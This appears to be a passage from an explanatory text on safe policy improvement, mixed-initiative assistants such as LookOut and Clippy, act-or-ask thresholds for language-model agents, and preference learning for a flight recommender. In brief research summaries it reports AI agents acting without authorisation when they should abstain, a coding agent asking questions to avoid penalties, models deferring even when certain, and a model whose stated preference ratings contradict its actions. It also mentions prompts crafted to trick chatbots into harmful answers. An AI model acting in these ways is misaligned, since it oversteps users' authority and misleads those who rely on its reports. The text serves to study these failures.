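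With about 75 days of data, the algorithm without a test was safe for this patient at least 95 per cent of the time, so the test mattered most before then. Her doctor, however, would have had no way to know that the algorithm without a test had become fairly safe. The cautious algorithm also began to make frequent changes at about 75 days, so the test caused little extra delay. Thomas and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten simulated adults, with 32 runs for each adult and each definition of harm, and the cautious algorithm's error rate stayed well below 5 per cent.

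The original patient's blood sugar was high more often after the changes. The safety test didn't cover high blood sugar, and the main objective penalized it less than low blood sugar. When Thomas and colleagues changed the safety test to cover time with high blood sugar instead, each of the 27 candidates either increased that time or did worse on the main objective, and the algorithm returned "no solution found" in all 32 runs. When they started from a poorer range of settings, the algorithm reduced both high and low blood sugar. So an operator who protects only one outcome should expect others to get worse, unless the baseline is poor enough that all of them can improve.

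The guarantee also doesn't cover the period when the calculator is gathering data. The doctor's range included settings that often caused low blood sugar, and the calculator had to try settings from the whole range before it could rule any out. The simulation omitted exercise, and the calculator didn't account for insulin still active from earlier injections. Thomas and colleagues said nobody should use the algorithm on patients as it stood, and Stanford News' *Stanford, UMass Amherst develop algorithms that train AI to avoid specific misbehaviors* reported that the group wasn't ready to test it on people.

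### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

The insulin algorithm accepts or refuses each candidate policy as a whole. Laroche and colleagues developed a method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, that decides separately for each action in each situation. The operator sets a minimum number of examples. If the records contain fewer examples of an action in a situation, the new policy takes that action there exactly as often as the baseline did. It can improve on the baseline only by changing how often it takes actions that meet the minimum.

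Suppose in some situation the baseline takes action A 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent, C 15 per cent and D 5 per cent. The records contain many examples of A, B and C but only two of D, both of which went very well. An ordinary learner may conclude that D is best and always choose it. Baseline bootstrapping keeps D at 5 per cent and gives the other 95 per cent to whichever of A, B and C has the best estimated results.

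Laroche and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 squares, where an agent tried to reach the opposite corner but moved in its chosen direction only 75 per cent of the time. They generated new data and trained new policies 100,000 times, then measured both the average result and the worst 1 per cent. An ordinary learner improved on the baseline on average, but its worst policies were disastrous, sometimes even with very large data sets, because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the data. With baseline bootstrapping, even the worst policies matched or beat the baseline, except that they fell slightly short when the threshold was low and the data covered only ten journeys.

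They also tried a simulated helicopter controlled by a neural network. Because the helicopter is almost never in exactly the same position twice, they counted similar situations instead of identical ones. The ordinary network did worse than the baseline on average. Networks with baseline bootstrapping beat it on average, and with a threshold of at least eight, the worst tenth of them also beat the worst tenth of the baseline's results.

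The method has a proof that, with high probability, the new policy will fall short of the baseline by no more than a set limit. But at practical thresholds, this limit can be very large. On the grid, where every policy scores between 0 and 1, the limit is more than 100 for a threshold of 20 and a 5 per cent chance of error. The evidence that low thresholds are safe therefore comes from the experiments.

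Copying a poor baseline limits improvement. In tests with a bad baseline and little data, an ordinary learner improved more and was also safe. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced the sharp threshold with a limit that allows larger changes where the estimates are more certain, and this version improved more on the baseline. The operator also may not know the baseline exactly, for example when the records come from doctors' decisions. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimated the baseline from the records, with little loss of performance.

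### Better averages and surprising actions

Both methods evaluate a policy by its average result, which can improve even as some individual results get worse. Suppose a patient has ten mild episodes of low blood sugar in a hundred days, each with a penalty of 1. A new policy that replaces these with two severe episodes, each with a penalty of 4, lowers the total from 10 to 8. With enough data the new policy could pass the test, but the patient may reasonably prefer the old one. Thomas and colleagues gave severe episodes more weight by making the penalty grow with the square of the distance from the target, but someone still has to decide whether that weight is enough.

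Baseline bootstrapping keeps an agent's behaviour familiar in rare situations, which is valuable because users have little experience of them. But it allows large changes in common situations, where users have the firmest expectations. In the example with four actions, C may be better on average, but a user who is used to seeing A half the time might now see C 95 per cent of the time.

The doctor's limits on CR and CF do more than the statistical test to make individual doses predictable for the patient. If her blood sugar is on target and she eats 60 grams of carbohydrate, a CR between 8.5 and 11 gives her about 5.5 to 7.1 units. The algorithm can never leave that range, whatever it learns. The doctor can also read the new policy easily, because it is a smaller pair of ranges. Thomas and colleagues noted that a more complex policy might perform better but would be much harder to interpret.

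### Repeated changes and changing conditions

An agent that keeps learning needs many tests, and each one is another chance to approve a bad change. The 2015 paper on high-confidence policy improvement understated this risk. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the limit on the total probability of error after k rounds from 2δ to kδ, capped at 1, where δ is the error tolerance for each round. If an operator runs a test every month with a 5 per cent tolerance, the limit is 60 per cent after a year and 100 per cent after 20 months, when there is no guarantee left. The true risk may be lower than these limits.

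An operator who knows the number of updates in advance, perhaps because a regulator has approved an update plan, can divide the tolerated risk among the updates. In the Hoeffding example, twelve tests with a total risk of 5 per cent would each need about 560 trials instead of 306. For an agent with no fixed number of updates, Thomas and colleagues suggested confidence sequences, bounds that remain valid however often the operator checks them. In 2019 they had not yet built an algorithm that used such bounds.

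A harder problem is that all these guarantees hold only if the future resembles the data. If a patient takes up running, her old records may no longer show how much insulin she needs. "No solution found" isn't necessarily safe either, because it leaves the baseline in place, which may now give her too much insulin.

One response is to test only on recent records, but there may be too few of them. At one score a day, the Hoeffding example requires ten months in which nothing important changes. Another response is to require a larger improvement. If the operator believes that new conditions could reduce the new policy's advantage by up to 0.03, the lower bound has to reach 0.58 instead of 0.55, which takes about 940 trials. But the operator has to get the 0.03 from knowledge of the patient, because it can't be estimated from the old records. Thomas and colleagues listed statistical bounds that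 allow for slightly different future data as an open question.

### The same test for a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-part method to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to score new answers, which provides the reward. Chittepu and colleagues trained separate models to score helpfulness and harm. They then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm under a deliberately strict limit, and tested the result on prompts they had set aside. If the upper bound on average harm is too high, the algorithm returns "no solution found", and the operator can go back to the earlier model.

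In 30 trials with a small model of about 1.5 billion weights and a tolerated error of 10 per cent, the method never produced an unsafe model. This is consistent with the guarantee but only just enough to support it, because a method with a true error rate of 9 per cent would still have about a 6 per cent chance of no failures in 30 trials. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the trials didn't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one.

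A separate comparison on a larger model tested five limits of increasing strictness, each once. The new method met all five. An existing method, which has no final test, exceeded the two strictest. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated the new method's answer less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

For most of these results, "harm" means the score from the learned model, so the guarantee depends on how accurately that model scores harm. The guarantee also limits only the average harm, so a few very harmful answers could go unnoticed among thousands of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues assumed that prompts in use would resemble those in the test, but acknowledged that harmful requests may become more common and that users may reword them to avoid detection. Some users of a language model deliberately look for prompts that its operator never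 tested, whereas a patient's metabolism doesn't change in order to defeat the dose calculator.

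## A calendar assistant that weighs whether to act

A dose calculator has to recommend a dose before every meal, but an office assistant can act, do nothing, or ask its user what she wants. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described an assistant called LookOut that chose among these options by estimating how good each would be for the user. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, wanted to get past the argument between Shneiderman and Maes. He thought an agent could share a task with a person who kept direct control, as long as the agent allowed for its uncertainty about what she wanted.

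LookOut worked with Microsoft Outlook, an email and calendar program. Suppose a colleague writes, "Can we meet tomorrow at three about the budget?" Ordinarily the user would open her calendar, find the day, and type in the time and subject. LookOut could do this for her when she opened the message. It counted from the date of the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's message meant today. It then filled in an appointment, which she could correct and save. If LookOut couldn't identify a time, it showed her the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to her. Horvitz noted that even a wrong guess put the user in roughly the right part of the calendar, so she had little to undo.

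### Estimating what the user wants

Before doing any of this, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something or see her calendar. It used a linear support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into two groups. The program gives each text feature, such as a word or phrase, a weight, then adds up the weights for a message and turns the total into a probability. Horvitz's team first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

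LookOut then kept learning from its user. If she opened her calendar within a set time after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as relevant. It used the stored messages to update its estimates on a schedule she could choose. The schedule helps with predictability because she knows when the assistant's behaviour might change.

These labels came from what she did, which is only a rough guide to what she wanted. If she read a newsletter and then checked her calendar for some other reason, LookOut would store the newsletter as a message about scheduling. The even split in the original training set could also skew the program's estimates. Suppose the program assumes that half of all messages concern meetings, and gives one message a 75 per cent probability of being about a meeting. If only one in ten of this user's messages concerns a meeting, the same evidence supports a probability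 of 25 per cent. Unless the designer corrects for this, the assistant will act far too often.

A second model determined how long LookOut waited before offering help. Horvitz's team measured how long people read a message before turning to the calendar, and found that the time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off. LookOut's wait followed the same pattern. LookOut could also learn an individual user's timing, or the user could set a fixed delay.

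### The threshold for acting

Whether LookOut should act at a given probability depends on how much the user gains from a correct guess and loses from a wrong one. Let p be the probability that she wants the service, and write u(act, wanted) for the utility of acting when she wants it, and so on for the other outcomes. The expected utility of each option is the average of its two utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

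EU(act) = p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted)

EU(nothing) = p · u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(nothing, unwanted)

The threshold p* is the probability at which the two are equal. Let b be the benefit of a correct action, u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted), and let h be the harm of a mistaken one, u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). At the threshold, p* · b = (1 − p*) · h, so

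p* = h / (h + b)

If a mistaken action does as much harm as a correct one does good, the assistant should act whenever p is above 50 per cent. If the harm is nine times as great as the good, p has to be above 90 per cent.

Asking is a third option, with one utility if the user wants the service and another if she doesn't. A needless question usually bothers her less than an unwanted action, but asking delays a service she does want. The utilities in this table are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

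| Option | Utility if she wants the service | Utility if she doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1p |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6p |

If p is 0.6, acting has an expected utility of 0.68, asking 0.76 and doing nothing 0.64, so the assistant asks. Doing nothing and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.6p = 0.7 + 0.1p, or p ≈ 0.43. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1p = 0.2 + 0.8p, or p ≈ 0.71. The assistant therefore does nothing below 0.43, asks between 0.43 and 0.71, and acts above 0.71. If it couldn't ask, it would do nothing below about 0.57 and act above that.

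### What the user can foresee

The thresholds move when circumstances change one of the utilities. In Horvitz's example, an unwanted action is worse than usual for a user who is concentrating on another task. If its utility falls from 0.2 to 0, the assistant needs a probability of 0.78 instead of 0.71 before it acts, while the lower threshold stays at 0.43. A user in a hurry loses more when the assistant fails to help. If the utility of doing nothing when she wants the service falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the assistant starts asking at 0.33 instead of 0.43.

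Questions can become a nuisance too. If the utility of a needless question drops from 0.7 to 0.5, the assistant asks only when p is between 0.56 and 0.60. If the utility drops below about 0.47, asking is never the best option, so the assistant does nothing when p is below 0.57 and acts when p is above it.

LookOut came with default utilities, but users could replace them or set the two thresholds directly. If a user sets the threshold for acting at 0.9, and LookOut's probabilities are accurate, then on average no more than one in ten of its actions will be unwanted, however much it has learned. She still can't tell from the threshold which messages it will act on, because that depends on the probability for each message. Retraining can also move a kind of message across the threshold.

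LookOut had a setting that helped with this. In manual mode, it acted only when the user clicked its icon, but it could put a red check mark on the icon whenever it would otherwise have acted. If she pointed at the icon, she saw a summary of what LookOut would have done. She could read these summaries for a week and turn on automatic help once she knew what to expect. Horvitz presented the controls as a design and didn't measure whether they made LookOut easier to predict.

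### Learning utilities by asking

Few people could say whether an unwanted calendar window has a utility of 0.2 or 0.3 for them. An agent can infer such numbers from a person's choices, as a flight recommender later did, or it can ask easier questions. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, worked out how a program can pick those questions.

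They started from an established question called the standard gamble. The person chooses between a guaranteed outcome and a lottery that gives the best possible outcome with probability s and the worst one otherwise. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, the lottery has an expected utility of s, so if she prefers the guaranteed outcome, its utility for her must be greater than s. An interviewer normally repeats the question with different values of s until the person can't decide, then moves on to the next outcome. This can take hours when there are many outcomes, and people's answers are least reliable near the point where they can't decide.

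The program by Chajewska and colleagues kept a probability distribution over the utilities a person might have, rather than trying to find exact utilities. It first learned this distribution from the recorded utilities of other people, then used it to find the strategy with the highest expected utility. After each answer, it ruled out the utilities that the answer contradicted and recalculated the best strategy.

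To choose its next question, the program calculated each question's value of information, which is how much the answer would improve the decision on average. For a yes-or-no question, this is

value = Pr(yes) · V(yes) + Pr(no) · V(no) − V(now)

where V(now) is the expected utility of the best strategy before the answer, and V(yes) and V(no) are the expected utilities of the best strategy after each possible answer.

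Suppose the calendar assistant doesn't know how much its user minds an unwanted action, and gives equal probability to utilities of 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2. For a message with a p of 0.7, an assistant using the average would ask whether she wants a meeting scheduled, with an expected utility of 0.77. If it knew the utility was 0.4, it would schedule the meeting at once, with an expected utility of 0.82. If it knew the utility was 0, it would still ask. A question that settled how much she minds is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.77 − 0.77 = 0.025. If p were 0.3, the assistant would do nothing in either case, and the question would be worth nothing for this message. A gain of 0.025 may not justify interrupting her for one message, but her answer could improve hundreds of later decisions.

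Chajewska and colleagues' program stopped asking questions when the expected loss from stopping fell below a set limit. The loss is how much worse the program's recommended strategy would be for the person answering than the best possible strategy. They tested the program on decisions about prenatal testing, using the recorded utilities of 51 pregnant women. Two tests could detect Down's syndrome early in pregnancy, but both increased the risk of miscarriage. Doctors had been recommending testing to all women over 35, even though the best choice depended heavily on how each woman felt about the possible outcomes.

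The model had 108 outcomes. With a loose limit on the expected loss, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and with a strict limit it needed 5.9 to 9.0. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss was at most 0.04 with the loose limit and 0.015 with the strict one. The worst losses were much higher, at 0.28 and 0.087 respectively. The program took its answers from the recorded utilities, so the test didn't show how well women would cope with the questions.

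Another problem is that a person's utilities may change over the years she uses an assistant. Chajewska and colleagues suggested that a program could also represent the probability of such a change, but they left this for future work.

### Lumiere and the Office Assistant

Two years before the LookOut paper, Microsoft released a much better-known helper, the Office Assistant, whose animated paper clip people called Clippy. Some of its technology came from Lumiere, a research project that began in 1993. Horvitz's *Lumiere Project* gives a first-hand account of how the research and the product differed.

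Lumiere's prototypes estimated what help a user might need from her recent actions, the state of the program and the words of any question she had typed. They also estimated the probability that she would welcome an offer of help. When this probability passed a threshold, a small window appeared without interrupting her typing. If she ignored the window, it displayed a brief apology and closed. She could change the threshold by moving a slider in the window towards "bother me less" or "bother me more".

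The Office Assistant used Lumiere's probabilistic methods only when a user asked for help. For unrequested tips, the Office team used fairly simple rules that brought the character to the front of the screen. When Horvitz's group heard of this plan, they worried that the tips would distract people. Salon (1997) reported that Horvitz played down the assistant's intelligence, and that the software inferred a question's likely topic from its keywords.

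SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy* describes how even new users came to dislike Clippy after it made the same suggestion several times. It cites a Microsoft engineer, Chris Pratley, who said that the assistant was optimised for first-time use. Clippy kept interrupting after its help had lost most of its value. Unpredictability wasn't the main complaint, since someone who has seen a tip five times can easily predict the sixth.

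Some people liked the assistant. Hardcore Software, a memoir by someone who worked on it, describes a visit to an investment bank in San Francisco. The chief information officer was furious about the assistant because he saw no use for it and it made each computer more expensive. But all the support staff were running it and loved it. People who differ this much need different thresholds, and Lumiere's slider would have let them choose their own. However, Horvitz was comparing the product with his own group's design, and these accounts don't include a side-by-side test. Users might have found Lumiere's offers annoying too.

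### Language models that act, ask or wait

A language-model agent usually has no written threshold, but researchers can estimate one from its choices. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) did this for eight models. Each model made predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and the researchers told it how accurate a simple statistical rule was in cases of that kind. The model then either acted on its prediction or passed the decision to a person.

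Suppose a wrong action does harm w and the person's time has value t, measured in the same units. The model should act only if its probability of being right is above 1 − t/w, which is Horvitz's threshold with utilities set by w and t. If w is four times t, the threshold is 75 per cent.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each model would pass on half of its decisions. For GPT-5-mini it was 53 per cent, and for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family, it was 91 per cent. Two other models had estimates above 100 per cent, meaning they would tend to pass on a decision even when certain to be right. The researchers hadn't specified in this test how bad a wrong decision was compared with passing, so none of these thresholds was wrong. But an operator who replaced one model with another could get an assistant that asked far more or far less often, and couldn't have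 predicted this from the models' size or accuracy.

When the researchers told the models that the penalty for a mistake was four times the penalty for asking, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65 to 76 per cent. With more reasoning as well, it reached 87 per cent. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, improved substantially only with both, from 62 to 79 per cent. After training that taught it to write out the penalty calculation, Qwen chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of task left out of the training. However, the calculation relied on the accuracy figure in the prompt. Without it, Qwen made up a figure, usually too high, and got only about 84 per cent of the choices right.

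*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a program that uses value of information to decide when a language-model agent should ask its user a question. REVOIR lists several things the user might mean and simulates how she would answer a question in each case. It asks only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking. In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' hidden preferences when it had examples of other users. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. The number of questions alone is weak evidence of whether an agent is trying to find out what its user wants, since a coding agent later learned to ask in order to avoid penalties.

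Unlike LookOut's rule, REVOIR takes into account that a user can correct an action afterwards and that her correction is informative too. In a question-answering test, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its actions. All the users in these experiments were simulated, and real ones may be less patient or less clear.

An expected-utility rule can also justify acting without permission if the expected benefit is large enough. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes a rule for choosing among staying silent, asking, assisting and acting, and argues that a large benefit can't substitute for authorisation. Current models often act when they should abstain. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, one calling for action and the other for abstention. The best model got both right in 59.5 per cent of the pairs. On average, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher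 on the tasks that called for action.

A model may also choose differently in a questionnaire than it does at work. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models short scenarios about tasks such as managing files and calendars. In one pair, the agent could reschedule a meeting. The user had asked for this in the first scenario, but in the second she had only asked the agent to look for conflicts. When Pochampally showed the models a proposed action and asked them what to do, all ten were much less likely to act if the user hadn't requested it.

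Pochampally then gave the models some of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5 per cent of its judgements, but it asked in only 4.2 per cent of the tasks. The reason isn't clear, because the two tests differed in several ways. For example, the task instructions never mentioned permission. In a separate test, three of the models received written rules that specified when to ask, and they followed them at least 97 per cent of the time. An operator who wants to know when an agent will ask should therefore write the rule down and check the agent's behaviour on real tasks.

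## A flight recommender that infers what its user prefers

LookOut's users had to accept its default utilities or set their own, and Chajewska and colleagues' program learned utilities by asking questions. An agent can also infer what a person values from her choices. If she books the cheapest flight three times, an assistant might start recommending cheap flights. It has to decide how much to conclude from three bookings, because a wrong conclusion will affect every later recommendation.

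In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models infer a user's preferences from the user's choices. They compared the models with a program that makes the best possible use of each choice, then trained some of the models to imitate that program.

### Turning choices into probabilities

To learn from choices, an agent needs a choice model, which gives the probability that a person with certain preferences will pick each option. In a softmax model, the probability of picking option a is

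P(a) = e^(β·u(a)) / Σ e^(β·u(b))

where u is the person's utility for an option and the sum covers every option b on offer, including a. The number β describes how reliably she picks the best one. If β is 0, she picks at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always picking the option with the highest utility. With two options and a β of 1, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

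Only the difference between the two utilities matters. If a is better by about 1.4, she picks it 80 per cent of the time.

Suppose a user cares mainly about price or mainly about time, and the recommender starts with even odds. Each trip offers a cheap, slow flight and an expensive, fast one. A price-minded user picks the cheap flight 80 per cent of the time, and a time-minded user picks it 30 per cent of the time. The user picks the cheap flight. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that she is price-minded:

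P(price | cheap) = P(cheap | price) · P(price) / P(cheap)

P(cheap) is the overall probability of a cheap choice, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. The new probability is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.55, or 73 per cent. The predicted probability that she will choose the cheap flight next time is 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.3, or 66 per cent. The recommender repeats this calculation after every trip.

| Her choices so far | Probability that she is price-minded | Forecast of a cheap choice next |
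|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 55% |
| Cheap | 73% | 66% |
| Cheap, cheap | 88% | 74% |
| Cheap, cheap, fast | 67% | 64% |

An assistant like LookOut would compare this forecast with its threshold before booking anything. The forecast can never rise above 80 per cent, because even a price-minded user sometimes takes the fast flight. If the designer had assumed that price-minded users always choose the cheap flight, the single fast choice would have cut the probability of "price" to zero, and no later choice could have raised it.

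### Five rounds of flights

In the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, an assistant recommended one of three flights to a simulated user in each of five rounds. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. After each recommendation, the assistant learned which flight the user had chosen.

Each simulated user had a hidden weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of the four features. A user with a weight of −1 on price strongly preferred cheap flights, and one with a weight of 1 strongly preferred expensive ones. There are 5⁴ = 625 combinations of weights, and the researchers left out the one in which every weight is 0, which left 624. A user multiplied each feature of a flight by its weight, added up the results and always chose the flight with the highest total.

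The ideal program, called the Bayesian Assistant, began by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice, it eliminated every user who would have chosen differently. It then averaged the weights of the remaining users and recommended the best flight for that average. The researchers tested each assistant after every round on 100 new sets of flights. The Bayesian Assistant predicted the user's choice 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

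Most of the language models hardly improved between the first round and the fifth. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, stayed at 37 per cent. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40 to 42 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45 to 51. Llama 3 70B did best, rising from 45 to 58. People playing the assistant went from 39 to 47 per cent. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

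Gemma did no better with thirty rounds, or with instructions to reason step by step. It reached only 38 per cent even when the researchers put the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences in the prompt, so it had trouble applying preferences as well as inferring them. All these models are now well behind the strongest ones. Qiu and colleagues left open whether larger models, or models trained to reason in words, would also benefit from the training they tried next.

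### Training on educated guesses

The researchers trained three small models in two ways. In oracle teaching, a model learned from conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In Bayesian teaching, it learned from conversations with the Bayesian Assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. Each method used 6,240 conversations. The table shows accuracy after the first round and after the fifth.

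| Model | Before training | After oracle teaching | After Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant works better as a teacher than the oracle, even though it makes mistakes and the oracle is always right. A likely reason is that the oracle's early recommendations depend on knowledge that isn't in the conversation, so the model can't learn how to reach them. The Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones, always follow from the user's choices so far.

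The mistakes alone don't explain the difference, because Gemma reached only 45 per cent when the researchers made the oracle recommend a random wrong flight 40 per cent of the time. The result also didn't depend on the Bayesian Assistant starting with the right assumptions about users. The trained model reached 71 per cent when the Assistant started from Gemma's own assumptions about what people like, and 66 per cent when it started from the opposite assumptions.

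Training on flights also helped the models with other tasks. On hotel recommendations, which they hadn't seen in training, the three models with Bayesian teaching reached 66, 65 and 59 per cent, up from 37, 41 and 36. Another test was a shopping task with real product descriptions, where a user might want a machine-washable shirt in a certain size. An exact Bayesian program is hard to write for this task because there are too many possible preferences. The models trained on flights reached 73, 70 and 69 per cent, up from 54, 59 and 43, while models trained directly on shopping reached 81 to 84 per cent. On the shopping task, Qwen did about as well with oracle teaching as with Bayesian teaching.

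The model adapts to each user only through the choices recorded in the conversation, and its weights stay fixed after training. The operator can therefore test one model thoroughly instead of a different one for every user.

### Asking the model what it has inferred

A user could predict recommendations more easily if she knew what the model had concluded about her. Qiu and colleagues had the simulated user ask the model questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" They then compared the flight implied by its answers with the one it recommended. After Bayesian teaching, the flights matched 81 per cent of the time for both Gemma and Llama, up from 46 per cent for Gemma and 32 per cent for Llama.

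Qwen's stated ratings matched its recommendations only 35 per cent of the time, even after Bayesian teaching. Qwen recommended the right flight in 68 per cent of cases, but its ratings implied the right flight in only 36 per cent, barely better than chance. A user who relied on these ratings would have a poor idea of what Qwen would recommend. An operator who wants to show users such ratings should first check them against the model's behaviour.

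In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined the internal activity of the same trained models, mainly Gemma. They trained simple programs called probes to read the estimated preferences from this activity. They then altered the activity to insert a different preference, and checked whether the recommendation changed in exactly the cases where the Bayesian Assistant's would have. The model with Bayesian teaching responded correctly 77 per cent of the time. The model with oracle teaching scored 52 per cent, close to chance, so it apparently made little use of the preferences that the probes had found in it.

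The model trained with Bayesian teaching also made milder mistakes. When it disagreed with the Bayesian Assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52 per cent and the assistant's last choice 17 per cent. But its conclusions were harder to correct than a line in a memory file. Changing a single point in the network had no effect, so Tsvilodub and colleagues had to alter many positions across eight layers.

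### Choices that fit several explanations

One of the simulated users strongly preferred early departures, weakly preferred short flights, and didn't care about price. The first two flights she chose happened to be the cheapest. In the third round, she chose a 6:00 a.m. flight for $370 over a 10:00 p.m. flight for $280. Sixty per cent of the people who played her assistant had recommended the $280 flight. Gemma with Bayesian teaching had recommended the early one, but price alone could explain her first two choices, so this one success is weak evidence.

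A good record can hide this problem. Suppose that on ten trips the cheap flight is also the fastest, and that price-minded and time-minded users are equally likely to choose it. The recommender suggests that flight and is right every time, but it has learned nothing about which kind of user it serves. On the first trip where the cheap flight is slow, its forecast is still at its initial 55 per cent. A user who judged the recommender by its ten successes would trust it too much.

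The Bayesian Assistant deals with this by keeping every explanation that fits instead of settling on one. The designer can also look for more informative choices. A choice between two flights that differ only in price reveals more about a user than a choice between two that differ in everything. When Qiu and colleagues picked the most informative sets of flights, the Bayesian Assistant became almost perfect after five rounds. The trained models improved too, especially the one with Bayesian teaching, but levelled off sooner. But the user may not want to see the most informative flights, so asking her a question is sometimes better.

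### Hidden context

Sometimes the recommender lacks the information that would explain a choice. Suppose a user takes holidays and business trips equally often, and the recommender can't tell them apart. She picks the cheap flight on 80 per cent of holidays and 30 per cent of business trips, or 55 per cent overall. A recommender that treats her as either always price-minded or always time-minded will often assign a very high probability to one or the other by chance. If she picks the cheap flight on 13 of 20 trips, it will assign a 98 per cent probability to her being price-minded. If she picks it on 9, it will assign a 99 per cent probability to her being time-minded. Both counts are quite likely, but both conclusions are wrong because her preference depends on the type of trip.

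*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context. It also arises when a system learns from many people at once. In one example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions and asks users which answers they prefer. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, although poorer students badly need the information.

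They proved that the usual Bradley-Terry method ranks options in such cases by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an option to the alternatives:

BC(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

This measures how often people prefer an option, not how much it matters to them. Suppose 80 per cent of students lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, and the other 20 per cent, who are poorer, gain 20. Including the grant then raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. If the poorer students gained only 2 units, including it would lower average utility by 0.4 units. In both cases, 80 per cent of students would prefer to leave it out. The comparisons would be identical, so no learning method could use them to tell the cases apart, however many it had. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in general that comparisons with hidden context can't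 always identify the option with the highest average utility. Because the method works like a vote, people may also have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, can at least detect that something is missing. Instead of one utility for each option, the program estimates a range, for example as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that people prefer a to b is then

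P(a over b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. A wide range means that people's judgements of the option depend on something the program can't see. Unlike the uncertainty in the flight experiment, this spread doesn't disappear with more data.

They tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers. Some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, but the program wasn't given the question each rater had answered. The answers themselves explained 89 per cent of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data alone, 77 per cent for the harmlessness data alone, and 53 per cent for the two combined. So the program had detected that information was missing.

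An operator can also use the ranges to make an agent more cautious. The researchers tried prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary scoring model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent of these prompts. A distributional model that used a score near the bottom of each answer's range did so for 13 per cent. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66 per cent instead of 68. For the traveller, a wide range on cheap flights would be a reason to ask what kind of trip she is planning. The method can't determine what to ask, because it detects a missing factor without identifying it.

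### Preferences that change

The simulated users in the flight experiment kept the same preferences throughout, but a real user may start avoiding flights with stops after having a child. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) followed 1,554 interests of its personas over time. About 77 per cent were reinforced by repeated activity, 13 per cent faded, 8 per cent were emerging, and the rest were brief bursts.

A recommender that assumes fixed preferences can be slow to detect a change. Suppose the user in the earlier example picks the cheap flight ten times in a row. The recommender then assigns a probability of more than 99.9 per cent to her being price-minded. If she later gets a better job and begins to choose fast flights, she has to choose eight in a row before that probability falls below 50 per cent.

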